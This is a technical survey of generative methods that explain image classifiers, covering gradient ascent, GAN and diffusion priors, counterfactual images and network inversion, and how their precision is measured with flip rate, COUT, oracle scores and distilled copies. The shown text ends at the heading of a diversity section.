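# Comparing generative methods that explain image classifiers: precision, diversity, image quality and architecture coverage

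## How generated images are used to explain a classifier

An image classifier takes an image $x$, stored as a long list of pixel values, and returns a score $f_c(x)$ for every class $c$ on its list. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities $p(c \mid x)$ that add up to one, and the classifier chooses the class with the highest probability. Modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of fitted weights, and nobody can tell from those weights why one photograph is classified as "zebra" and another as "horse". Generative explanation methods synthesise images for which the classifier gives some chosen output, and a person then looks at what is in them. The trained network being explained is the *classifier under test*, and the images made for it are a *generative explanation*.

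The more common explanation is a heat map laid over a photograph, which colours the pixels that contributed most to the decision. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, point out that such a map shows where the relevant features are but not what pattern is there. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, give the example of a smile classifier that misclassifies people wearing sunglasses. A heat map would mark the sunglasses. An edited photograph of the same face without them, which the classifier gets right, shows what change would alter the decision.

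A heat map also needs an existing photograph, and real photographs usually show several things together. If a neuron responds to a picture of a lawn mower on a lawn, it may or may not be responding to the grass. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) argues that if an image built from scratch to excite the "lawn mower" neuron contains grass, we can be more confident that the neuron has learned to use the grass. This holds only if the grass comes from the classifier and not from the software that generated the image. The same concern applies to most of the methods below.

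### Three objectives

*Class synthesis* starts from nothing and looks for an image that pushes one score as high as possible:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x}\,\bigl[f_c(x) - R(x)\bigr]$$

Here $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural. The score can also be the activation of a single neuron inside the network, hence the older names activation maximisation and feature visualisation. *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) synthesised images for the class "padlock" on a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The images showed a wood pattern but no padlock. Presumably many padlocks in the training photographs hang on wooden doors.

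A *counterfactual image* starts from a given photograph $x$ and looks for the smallest realistic change that moves the decision to a chosen class $y'$. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, write this as

$$x' = \arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x') = y' \ \text{ and } \ x' \in \mathcal{M}$$

where $F$ gives the classifier's decision, $d$ is a distance between images and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of realistic images. Most software minimises a weighted sum instead, a classification loss for $y'$ plus $\lambda$ times the distance, because gradients handle a sum more easily than a hard constraint. In an example from Rodríguez and colleagues, four edited portraits of one bald man all change the classifier's output. In some of them the man has grown hair, which is no surprise. In the others he is still bald, so something besides hair moved the decision, and those portraits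 expose a weakness.

*Inversion* prescribes the classifier's output and asks which inputs produce it. In the notation of *TIE* (2025), a framework for detecting unfamiliar inputs, the objective is

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}\bigl(f(x),\, y\bigr)$$

with optional extra terms for realism or variety. The target $y$ can be a full set of probabilities and not just a winning class. A classifier throws away most of the information in an image, so many inputs share one output, and a good part of the work on inversion goes into returning many of them.

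In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) generate images to which handwritten-digit classifiers assign chosen probabilities. One of their two methods starts from those probabilities and undoes the softmax, then each layer in turn. A linear layer with more inputs than outputs has a null space, a set of directions in which the input can change without affecting the output. Adding random vectors from that space at every layer gives a different image each time. The other method applies a root-finding algorithm to the whole network, and they used it on two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Every image they show scored at least 0.9 for the intended digit and at most 0.1 for the others. The images from a one-layer network look faintly like digits, but those from deeper networks, including a transformer that classifies 99.8% of digits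 correctly, look like random noise.

### Gradient ascent and adversarial examples

Nearly all of these methods search with gradients. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains a network, can also compute how much a score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Gradient ascent nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the score, and repeats:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)$$

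The step size is $\eta$, and the classifier's weights stay fixed throughout.

Searching raw pixels this way produces useless pictures. If the search starts from a photograph, it reaches the target class after a change too faint for people to see. The result is an *adversarial example*, an image altered in a way that changes a classifier's decision but that people would not see as meaningful. If the search starts from random pixels, it ends at an image that resembles nothing, yet the classifier assigns it to the target class with high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues call this a "fooling" image.

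This happens because the space of possible images is so large. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and natural photographs fill only a thin sheet within the space of all such lists. Far more directions lead off the sheet than along it, and some of them raise the classifier's score very quickly. Looking for the smallest change makes the problem worse, because the shortest path across the decision boundary usually leaves the sheet. Cao and colleagues warn that putting too much weight on similarity produces adversarial examples for this reason.

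*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) formally relates counterfactual images to adversarial examples. The closest image to the original that the classifier assigns to class $y'$ is, by definition, an adversarial example. A counterfactual image $x'$ must also satisfy $q_{y'}(x') \geq \varepsilon$, where $q_{y'}$ is the probability density of real images of the target class. This plausibility constraint is the only difference between an attack and an explanation. Since $q_{y'}$ is unknown, every method has to substitute a model for it.

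Plain gradient ascent does produce usable pictures when the classifier is *robust*, meaning it was trained to resist small adversarial changes, because its prediction then tends to change only when the edits are visible and meaningful. But Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) note in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* that robust training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and a person who wants to understand a particular classifier has to explain it as it is, without retraining it.

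### Generative priors

A *generative prior* is a model of realistic images that stands in for the unknown density. Two older kinds matter here. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the code. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. In both cases a network $G$ turns a short code $z$ into an image, and the space of codes is the *latent space*. The search then moves to the codes:

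$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_{z}\,\bigl[f_c(G(z)) - \lambda \lVert z \rVert\bigr]$$

Nguyen and colleagues use this objective with $\lambda = 0.005$. The gradient runs from the class score back through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to the code. Only the code changes, so every image along the way is one the generator can produce.

Later in 2016 an overlapping team set out what each part of such a search does. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, start from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an image given a class is proportional to $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, and derive the update

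$$x \leftarrow x + \epsilon_1 \nabla_x \log p(x) + \epsilon_2 \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) + \epsilon_3\, \xi$$

The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the image towards a generic realistic image, the $\epsilon_2$ term moves it towards higher confidence in the class, and the $\epsilon_3$ term adds random Gaussian noise $\xi$ so that repeated runs end in different places. Fooling images result from setting $(\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2, \epsilon_3) = (0, 1, 0)$, which gives a search with no prior and no noise. The three weights correspond roughly to image quality, precision and diversity, three of the four properties on which one can compare these methods, and raising one weight does not improve the other two properties.

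A prior that restricts the search to realistic images also prevents it from revealing that a classifier responds to noise, as the digit networks of Pattichis and colleagues do. Pennisi and colleagues similarly object that a search with a GAN prior can find only the biases that the generator's training data allow it to depict.

### Diffusion and classifier guidance

Since 2022 most priors have been diffusion models. Such a model has a fixed noising process and a learned denoising process. Noising mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

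$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

As the step number $t$ grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards zero and the image disappears into the noise. A network learns to predict the noise in $x_t$, and this prediction gives a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\Sigma$ for the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and samples one cleaner image after another. To edit a photograph, it starts instead from a partly noised copy that keeps the photograph's layout.

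By itself the denoising heads for any realistic image. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, steer it with a classifier by shifting the mean at every step:

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t),\ \Sigma\bigr)$$

This is *classifier guidance*. The gradient points towards images to which the classifier gives a higher probability of class $y$, and the scale $s$ sets how far each step moves in that direction. A scale of $s$ replaces $p(y \mid x)$ with a distribution proportional to $p(y \mid x)^s$. When $s$ is above 1, this distribution is more sharply peaked, so the samples concentrate around the images with the highest probability of class $y$.

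With $s = 1$ on an unconditional model (one that takes no class label), the classifier gave the final images a probability of around 50% for the intended class, yet to the eye they did not show that class. Samples for "Pembroke Welsh corgi" became convincing only at around $s = 10$, and the classifier's probabilities then rose to nearly 100%. The price was variety. Between scale 1 and scale 10, a measure of how realistic the individual samples are went from 0.56 to 0.76, while recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones, dropped from 0.65 to 0.44. (Dhariwal and Nichol call the realism measure "precision", a different thing from precision in the sense of having the stated effect on the classifier.)

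Their guiding classifier was trained on noisy images. The classifier being explained has usually been trained only on clean ones, so its gradient on a partly noised image is not very informative. In *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) therefore denoise all the way to a clean image at every step, take the classifier's gradient there, and divide it by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ to convert it to a gradient for the noisy image. Because each step requires its own full denoising run, the computation grows with the square of the number of steps. A successor, FastDiME, estimates the clean image in one step and runs about 20 times faster, according to Sevellec and colleagues.

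Flow matching is a newer method related to diffusion. A network learns a velocity at each point along a path between image and noise, commonly the straight line $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$. Following this velocity from one end of the path to the other is deterministic and takes fewer steps than diffusion. Some recent methods compare the velocity's direction with that of the classifier's gradient.

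### From deep generator networks to flow matching

The 2016 deep generator network replaced hand-made penalties, such as blurring the image between steps, with a learned generator. Its images looked almost real but were nearly the same on every run. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* added noise and a better model of the codes fed to the generator, and its samples varied about as much as random photographs of the class.

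DiVE (Rodríguez et al., 2021) edits faces in the latent space of an autoencoder. It searches for several edits at once and penalises similarity between them. It can also block the latent directions that influence the classifier most, because otherwise it tends to explain a smile classifier with the obvious edit, a bigger smile.

DiME introduced diffusion models to counterfactual image generation in 2022, using nested denoising runs. The same three researchers followed it in 2023 with ACE, which uses an adversarial attack to edit the image. Before the classifier sees the image, ACE adds noise to it and then denoises it. This removes faint high-frequency patterns, so the attack can succeed only through changes that survive the filtering. Finally, ACE restores the original photograph wherever the edit was small.

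*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) optimised the diffusion model's inputs (the starting noise and the encoded text prompt) without changing the model itself. The same framework generates counterfactual images, images for single neurons, and images on which two classifiers disagree. The disagreement images showed that a classifier built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, labels a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon".

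*DiffExplainer* (2024) optimises only the prompt, and draws fresh noise at each step so that the finished prompt yields many different images. Its prompts are vectors that can't be read as English. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search to real words and uses a vision-language model to write a report on the classifier's biases from the resulting images.

LeapFactual introduced flow matching to classifier explanation in 2025. It moves an image's latent code back towards noise, conditioned on the current class, then forward again, conditioned on the target class. It needs only the classifier's decisions, not its gradients, so Cao and colleagues could also run it with human annotators in place of the classifier.

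At least five more methods built on flow models appeared in 2026:

- SCE-LITE-HQ takes large pretrained generators as they are and edits images of up to 1024 by 1024 pixels. Its gradients come from a smoothed copy of the classifier, so how well it explains the original depends partly on how good the copy is.
- Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, keep the image at one noise level, refine it there, and stop once the target class reaches a set probability.
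- Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, compare the classifier's pull with the flow's direction and weaken only the part of the pull that runs against the flow.
- CounterFlow learns a direct route from an image of one class to a similar image of another. The classifier shapes the route during training, and no classifier gradient steers the edit afterwards.
- *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026) applies guided flow editing to detectors of deepfakes.

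### Four properties

The methods differ in four properties. *Precision* is how reliably the images have the stated effect on the classifier under test; papers on counterfactual images call it validity. *Diversity* is how much the explanations for one input, class or output differ from one another. *Image quality* is how closely the images resemble real ones. *Generality* covers which classifier architectures and training methods the method works with, and what access to the classifier it needs.

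A method can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. The digit images of Pattichis and colleagues have almost perfect precision but no realism. *Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets* (2024) trains a generator to produce varied images for each label, and *Network Inversion and Its Applications* (2024) reports that such images are unlike anything in the classifier's training data, even though the classifier labels them with high confidence. The deep generator network produced good images with little variety, and they got worse the more the classifier's architecture differed from the one its generator had learned from. While tuning the network, Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable the image was.

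## Precision: does the image have the stated effect on the classifier?

Precision is the share of images that have the stated effect on the classifier. For example, if a method presents an edited portrait as one that the classifier labels "not smiling", running the portrait through the classifier shows whether it does. Measuring precision takes one classifier run per image and no human judges, so most papers report it, though under different names. *DISSECT* (2021) lists "importance", "compatibility with classifier" and "classification model consistency" among the earlier names.

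Dhariwal and Nichol measured "precision" as the share of generated samples that lie among real images, whereas precision here depends on whether an image has the stated effect on the classifier. For example, a flawless picture of a horse that the classifier was supposed to label a zebra, but didn't, counts only towards their measure.

### Counterfactual images: flip rate and COUT

For counterfactual images the usual measure is the *flip rate*. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, define it as

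$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{N_{\text{flipped}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

where $N_{\text{total}}$ counts every photograph for which the method attempted a counterfactual, and $N_{\text{flipped}}$ counts the attempts that changed the decision.

"Flipped" is ambiguous when there are more than two classes, because an image can leave its old class without reaching the target. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, describe their version as the share of images predicted to be of the target class, but their formula counts any change of class. In an ImageNet experiment by Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, one classifier assigned 45% of the edited images to the target class and almost none to the original class, so more than half ended up in other classes. Counting any change would have given that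 classifier a score near 100% instead of 45%. From here on, flip rate means the share that reaches the target, which Väth and colleagues call target accuracy.

The flip rate depends only on the finished image. *Counterfactual transition*, or COUT, also takes in the path from the photograph to the counterfactual. To compute it, one copies the edited pixels into the original photograph in $T$ batches, usually starting with the pixels that changed most, and records the classifier's probabilities after each batch. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), which credits the measure to Khorram and Fuxin, gives it as

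$$\mathrm{COUT} = \mathrm{AUPC}(y') - \mathrm{AUPC}(y)$$

where $y$ is the original class and $y'$ the target. AUPC, the area under the perturbation curve, is the average probability of a class along the path:

$$\mathrm{AUPC}(c) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(p(c \mid x^{(t)}) + p(c \mid x^{(t+1)})\bigr)$$

COUT is close to 1 if the first few pixels already move all the probability to the new class, and close to −1 if the decision flips only when the last pixels are added. The flip rate still counts an image of the second kind as a full success.

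*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports flip rates and COUT for three methods on a task that changes the apparent age of faces. DiME flipped 94.6% of the images with a COUT of −0.33, ACE flipped 63.5% with a COUT of 0.06, and the paper's own method flipped 96.2% with a COUT of 0.55. DiME's flip rate is 31 points higher than ACE's, but its COUT is worse. The paper interprets DiME's negative COUT as a sign that the classifier has little confidence in the new label. COUT measures the sparsity of the edit as well as precision, so an edit spread thinly over the whole face would also produce a negative value.

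### Class synthesis and network inversion

When a method generates images from scratch, precision is the share of them that the classifier assigns to the intended class. Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER this way on 30 ImageNet classes, with 100 images per class. On average, the classifier assigned 75.4 of the 100 to the intended class. This should be compared with 64.7 for an ordinary text-to-image model given only the class name, with no access to the classifier.

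For half of the 30 classes, annotators had marked the classifier's features as core, meaning that they belong to the object. On these classes, DEXTER scored 87.9 and the class name alone scored 86.4. For the other half, annotators had marked the features as spurious, and the scores were 63.0 and 43.1. Almost all of the gain therefore comes from classes where the classifier relies on something incidental, which images generated from the class name alone would often omit. Some classes were activated by all 100 images and others by only 20.

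DEXTER then builds its written report from only the images that activated the class. This filtering is sensible, but it makes the precision of those images 100% by construction, so the informative figure is the precision before filtering.

*Network inversion*, in the sense of the 2024 papers by Suhail and co-authors, trains a generator against a frozen classifier. The generator doesn't receive the label openly. It gets a random vector with one entry per class, whose largest entry marks the intended class, and later a matrix with the matching row and column set to one. Its loss has four terms:

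$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cosine}} + \delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ortho}}$$

The first two terms of the generator's loss penalise a mismatch between the classifier's output and the intended one, and the other two penalise images that resemble each other. *Inversion accuracy* is the percentage of generated images to which the classifier gives the intended label. *Network Inversion and Its Applications* reports training the generator to an inversion accuracy of over 95% before analysing the images.

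### Requesting a confidence: Bayes-TrEx

Sometimes the interesting request is a particular confidence, such as an image on which the classifier is torn evenly between a 1 and a 7. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, treat this as a sampling problem. Write $q$ for the requested confidences, $g$ for a generator that turns a latent code $z$ into an image, and $f$ for the classifier's output probabilities. Images that match $q$ exactly are so rare that a random search would never hit one, so Bayes-TrEx also accepts near misses and samples codes from

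$$p(z \mid q) \propto p(z)\;\mathcal{N}\bigl(q;\ f(g(z)),\ \sigma^2\bigr)$$

with $\sigma = 0.05$. The factor $p(z)$ favours images that are common under the generator, and the Gaussian factor favours images whose confidences are close to the request. A Markov chain then wanders through the codes and visits each in proportion to this product.

Precision here is the distance between requested and achieved confidence. When the request was for 0.5 confidence each in "1" and "7", the samples averaged 0.49 for both, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03. A request for full confidence in "coat" gave 0.98. The weakest result reported in the main comparison came from CLEVR, a dataset of rendered scenes of simple solids, where a request for full confidence in "two blue spheres" gave 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.25.

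An earlier version of the work, Booth, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks*, condensed the distance into one number, averaged over $n$ images and all classes $L$:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n\,|L|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{l \in L}\bigl|q_l - f_l(x_i)\bigr|$$

This number makes the method look more precise than it is. For a request of 0.46 each for 1 and 7 and 0.01 for every other digit, $\Delta$ was 6.2% with an autoencoder as the generator and 7.9% with a GAN. These values are low partly because the formula averages over ten digits, eight of which hardly matter. An image that the classifier calls a 1 with complete confidence misses the request badly, yet its $\Delta$ is only 10.8%. The separate confidences in the 2021 paper are much easier to interpret.

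This kind of search finds images that a test set lacks. Among 10,000 MNIST test digits, only 12 had a confidence between 40% and 60% for two classes at once, and they covered 10 of the 45 possible pairs of digits. Bayes-TrEx found ambiguous images for 38 pairs. It almost never succeeded with a GAN as the generator, either because the GAN made sampling hard or because the classifier is almost never undecided about sharp, realistic digits.

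Booth and colleagues used a control to find the cause of these failures. They trained another classifier to split its confidence between a digit and the next one up, then ran the same sampler with the same GAN. The sampler succeeded for all ten pairs, so the earlier failures were due to the original classifier. Few papers on generative explanations include such a control, and low precision is hard to interpret without one.

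### High scores on meaningless images

High precision is even harder to interpret. The digit networks that Pattichis and colleagues inverted give near-perfect scores to images that look like static. Their algorithms finish by running the candidate image through the network, then return either the image or an error. Every image they return therefore gets the requested output from the network, whatever it looks like, and the paper doesn't report how many errors occurred.

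Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, made such images on purpose by replacing the inversion generator's soft label vectors with vectors that put all the weight on one class. The classifiers then had almost perfect confidence on digits, clothing, house numbers and small colour photographs.

*Network Inversion and Its Applications* reports that inverted images activate a different set of features near the output than training images of the same class do. The classifier can therefore give an inverted "3" and a real 3 the same label using different features. When it does, the inverted image shows something the classifier responds to, but it is a poor guide to how the classifier handles real digits.

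A generative prior reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Bender and colleagues argue that a classifier's output has small local irregularities even among realistic images, and that a search for the smallest realistic change can settle in one of them. The edited photograph then looks realistic and flips the decision, but the change reveals nothing about what the classifier usually responds to. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) goes further for edits made directly to pixels, arguing that such counterfactuals can't be meaningful unless the classifier is robust.

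*Counterfactual Transition Graphs* (2026) compares methods by how often they change the classifier's label from one class to another, using a separate classifier for each pair of classes. Replacement methods produced realistic images but failed to change the label. Gradient methods changed it only by making the image unrealistic, so they would rank first if flip rate were the only measure.

### Second classifiers as a check

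The usual remedy is to show the image to another classifier. Adversarial changes tend to be specific to one network, so if a second network also assigns the image to the target class, the edit probably contains something more general. Papers differ in which second network they use and which images they count.

| Measure | Counts an image when | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | the classifier under test assigns the target class | all attempts |
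| Oracle score | the classifier and the oracle agree on any class | successful flips or all attempts, depending on the paper |
| Oracle target accuracy | the oracle assigns the target class | all attempts |
| Non-adversarial rate | a distilled copy also flips | successful flips |
| Non-adversarial flip rate | the classifier and its distilled copy both assign the target class | all photographs |

An *oracle classifier*, trained on labelled data independently of the classifier under test, stands in for human judgement of what an image shows. Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed the oracle score in 2021 and tested it on edited faces. One method that combines gradients with an autoencoder changed the classifier's decision on 81% of the faces, but the oracle agreed on only 33% of those. A method based on an invertible generative network changed the decision on 99%, and the oracle agreed on 90% of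 those. Plain gradient descent on pixels, which makes edits that Hvilshøj and colleagues describe as tiny and adversarial-like, changed the decision on 96%, and the oracle still agreed on 83% of those. That agreement is uncomfortably high for a measure meant to expose such edits. Hvilshøj and colleagues warn that an attack on one network may also work on the oracle.

The oracle score also depends on which model is used as the oracle. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same counterfactual images of handwritten digits twice, once with oracles trained on pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 and once with oracles trained on values from 0 to 1. The score for plain gradient descent dropped from 73% to 48%, although the ranking of the methods stayed the same. Oracle scores from papers that use different oracles are therefore not comparable.

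Väth and colleagues object that the oracle score counts agreement on any class, including the original one. If an edit does nothing, both networks still classify a cheetah as a cheetah, and the image counts as a success. Hvilshøj and colleagues avoid this by scoring only images whose predicted class flipped. Väth and colleagues instead replace the score with *oracle target accuracy*, which measures only how often the oracle assigns the target class. However, this also counts images that never changed the decision of the classifier under test.

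The *non-adversarial rate* of Bender and colleagues uses a different second network. They distil the classifier under test, which means training a fresh network, from different starting weights, to reproduce its outputs. The rate is the share of successful flips that also flip the copy:

$$\mathrm{NA} = \frac{N_{\text{flipped in both}}}{N_{\text{flipped}}}$$

Testing a counterfactual on a distilled copy of the classifier filters out flips that depend on the quirks of one particular set of weights. If the classifier under test relies on the background, a good copy will too, and a counterfactual that changes the background will flip both predictions. An oracle trained on better data would not change its prediction, so the two checks measure different things.

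Because the rate ignores failed attempts, it can look perfect for a method that hardly works. On one dataset a method flipped 3.4% of the images and had a non-adversarial rate of 100%. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, therefore added a joint measure over all $N$ photographs, with $f_{\text{sur}}$ for the distilled copy:

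$$\mathrm{NAFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\bigl[f(x'_i) = y'\bigr]\cdot\mathbb{1}\bigl[f_{\text{sur}}(x'_i) = y'\bigr]$$

The same paper acknowledges that this test passes any pattern that fools every network trained on the same data, and any method that ignores the photograph and returns a stock image of the target class. One method in the comparison scored well even though it often covered faces with masks and textures that no real face has.

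### Seven classifiers and 92,400 images

Väth and colleagues compared flip rates with oracle figures on a large scale. They re-implemented the core that DiME and DVCE share and varied two design choices. DVCE is another diffusion method from 2022 that steers the denoising with the classifier's gradient.

The first choice was clean-image prediction, where the classifier receives an estimate of the finished image instead of the noisy intermediate one. The other was a robust helper classifier, which DVCE introduced because the gradients of ordinary classifiers are noisy. At each step, DVCE projects the helper's gradient onto a cone of 30° around the gradient of the classifier under test, so the edit follows the helper only within that limit.

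Switching each choice on or off gives four variants, which Väth and colleagues tested on seven classifiers. For each combination of variant and classifier, they edited 50 photographs from each of six ImageNet classes towards eleven target classes, producing 3,300 images. The full set of 92,400 images took about two days on four A100 graphics processors. The main results cover only closely related pairs of classes, such as cheetah and leopard, or 300 images per classifier. Five of the classifiers also served as oracles for the others.

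The table gives the flip rate and the range of oracle target accuracy across the oracles. The figures for the reduced variants are derived from the changes that Väth and colleagues report.

| Classifier under test | Flip rate | Oracle target accuracy | Flip rate, no helper | Oracle target accuracy, no helper | Flip rate, no clean-image prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.84 | 0.66–0.76 | 0.84 | 0.65–0.76 | 0.84 |
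| AlexNet | 0.99 | 0.32–0.43 | 0.98 | 0.03–0.10 | 0.91 |
| U-Net encoder, trained on noisy images | 0.99 | 0.36–0.57 | 0.95 | 0.05–0.30 | 0.99 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.95 | 0.28–0.54 | 0.83 | 0.01–0.20 | 0.37 |
| Swin-L | 0.90 | 0.30–0.64 | 0.71 | 0.01–0.28 | 0.35 |
| SimCLR | 0.45 | 0.07–0.20 | 0.57 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.00 |
| AlexNet, untrained | 0.00 | 0.14–0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.00 |

The robust classifier ranks fifth of the six trained classifiers on flip rate, but first by a wide margin on oracle target accuracy. ConvNeXt, the most accurate classifier in the set at 87.8% on real photographs, classified 95% of its edited images as the target class, while the oracles classified between 28% and 54% of them that way.

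Some of that gap is due to the oracles' mistakes. AlexNet classifies only 63.3% of real photographs correctly and the robust ResNet-50 only 57.9%, so even perfect pictures of leopards wouldn't score 1. But AlexNet's error rate can't explain why it accepted 72% of the images made for the robust classifier and only 36% of those made for ConvNeXt.

The robust classifier's images also differed more from the originals, with an average distance of 0.38 on LPIPS, a measure designed to follow human perception, compared with 0.29 to 0.34 for the other trained classifiers. By the paper's measure of realism, they were less realistic than the images for every other trained classifier except SimCLR. A larger edit is more likely to change any network's prediction, so some of the agreement may reflect the size of the edits.

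Removing the helper barely changes the flip rates of AlexNet and the U-Net encoder and lowers those of ConvNeXt and Swin by 12 and 19 points. The oracle figures drop sharply, so flip rates alone understate the helper's effect. For ConvNeXt, 83% of the images still flip, but the robust oracle assigns only 1% of them to the target class.

Without clean-image prediction, the flip rate drops from 0.95 to 0.37 for ConvNeXt, from 0.90 to 0.35 for Swin, and to zero for SimCLR. It doesn't change for the robust ResNet-50 and the U-Net encoder, since both were trained on noisy images. AlexNet wasn't, but its flip rate drops by only 8 points. Väth and colleagues guess that such a small network learns few features, which happen to be robust to noise.

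SimCLR, which learned its features without labels, is the only classifier whose flip rate rises when the helper is removed. Väth and colleagues suspect that its gradient and the helper's often point in very different directions, so the projected compromise between them is not a useful direction.

Precision also depends on the target class. For the ten less suitable targets per source class, such as food or a landscape when the source is an animal, ConvNeXt's flip rate fell by 23 points and its oracle figures by 16 to 31. AlexNet's flip rate fell by only 3 points, to 0.96, but the oracles accepted roughly a fifth of its images. A benchmark that includes only easy pairs will therefore overstate precision.

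### What the untrained network shows about the helper

The last row of the table shows the results for an AlexNet with random weights, which has learned nothing, so its gradients carry no information about leopards. Its flip rate is zero, as expected. Yet the oracles assigned the target class to between 14% and 23% of the images. Without the helper, the figure is 4% or less, so the leopards must have come from the helper.

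The geometry of the cone makes this result expected. In a space with this many dimensions, two unrelated gradients are almost perpendicular, so projecting the helper's gradient onto a 30° cone around a meaningless direction gives a step at the edge of the cone. Because the sine of 30° is one half, the step's component along the helper's gradient is about half the step's length. Over many denoising steps, these components add up to a visible animal.

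SimCLR, a trained classifier, shows the same effect. Without clean-image prediction, its flip rate is zero, and all five of its oracle figures are within about 0.01 of those for the untrained network. When the gradient of the classifier under test is useless, the helper alone determines the image.

ConvNeXt scores only 7 points higher than the untrained network on the robust oracle and 40 points higher on Swin. These differences are a crude measure of ConvNeXt's contribution, because a helper may do more when it has a good gradient to work with. Still, some of the leopard features that seem to come from ConvNeXt probably come from the robust classifier.

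Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every image that the classifier under test doesn't assign to the target class. This rejection step would remove all images for the untrained network, but it does little for ConvNeXt, where 95% of the images pass. An image can flip the classifier because of a faint pattern and also contain spots that the helper added, and a person would naturally mistake the spots for the reason. Running the method with an untrained network is an easy way to find out how much content the software adds by itself.

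### Does low oracle agreement mean a bad method?

Väth and colleagues argue that their low oracle figures shouldn't count against the method, because it is meant to explain the classifier. If a classifier changes its decision when nothing relevant has changed, they say, an image showing this is a correct explanation and a good reason to trust the classifier less.

Low agreement with an oracle does not prove that a method is bad. Hvilshøj and colleagues used a dataset called FakeMNIST, in which the labels depend only on a strip of ten pixels in the top left corner and the handwritten digits are random. The correct counterfactual changes the strip and leaves the digit alone. An oracle trained on ordinary digits would give the same label before and after the change, so this perfect explanation would score zero.

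But the reply fits the ImageNet experiment less well, because the oracles there were trained on the same dataset as the classifiers under test. If ConvNeXt had learned a misleading cue from ImageNet, such as a typical background, the other networks would probably have learned it too, and a counterfactual that exploits it would get high agreement. (On FakeMNIST, an oracle trained on the FakeMNIST labels accepted 99.98% of the best method's images.) Low agreement among networks with the same training data points to something peculiar to one network, which is how adversarial examples usually behave. This argument is only suggestive, because networks with different architectures might still learn different shortcuts from the same photographs.

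A distilled copy of the classifier would better distinguish a classifier that relies on an irrelevant cue from a search that has only exploited an accident of the classifier's weights. In the first case, the copy should learn the same cue, so the image should change the copy's prediction but not that of an oracle trained on cleaner data. In the second case, the image should change neither prediction. Väth and colleagues didn't train copies, so we can't tell from their data which case applies.

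*Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets* suggests a check that needs no second network. Small disturbances tend not to change a classifier's label for an image that resembles the training data, but they tend to change it when the image is close to random. One could therefore add small disturbances to each counterfactual image and count how many images the classifier still assigns to the target class. If a little noise undoes the change of class, that change is unlikely to reflect stable behavior in the classifier.

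The most direct test is to state the supposed cue in words and change it in a fresh image without using the classifier's gradient. Booth and colleagues did this with a CLEVR scene that contained only cubes and cylinders, but which the classifier was 97.1% confident contained a sphere. A heat map highlighted a small red cylinder. When they removed that cylinder and rendered the scene again, the confidence fell to 0.1%. The renderer drew both scenes from a list of objects, so no adversarial pattern could have carried over. The same test applies to photographs, though the edit takes more work. If the leopard images show that ConvNeXt responds to a certain texture, adding that texture to new photographs of cheetahs should also shift its decision.

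## Diversity: do the images show different reasons?

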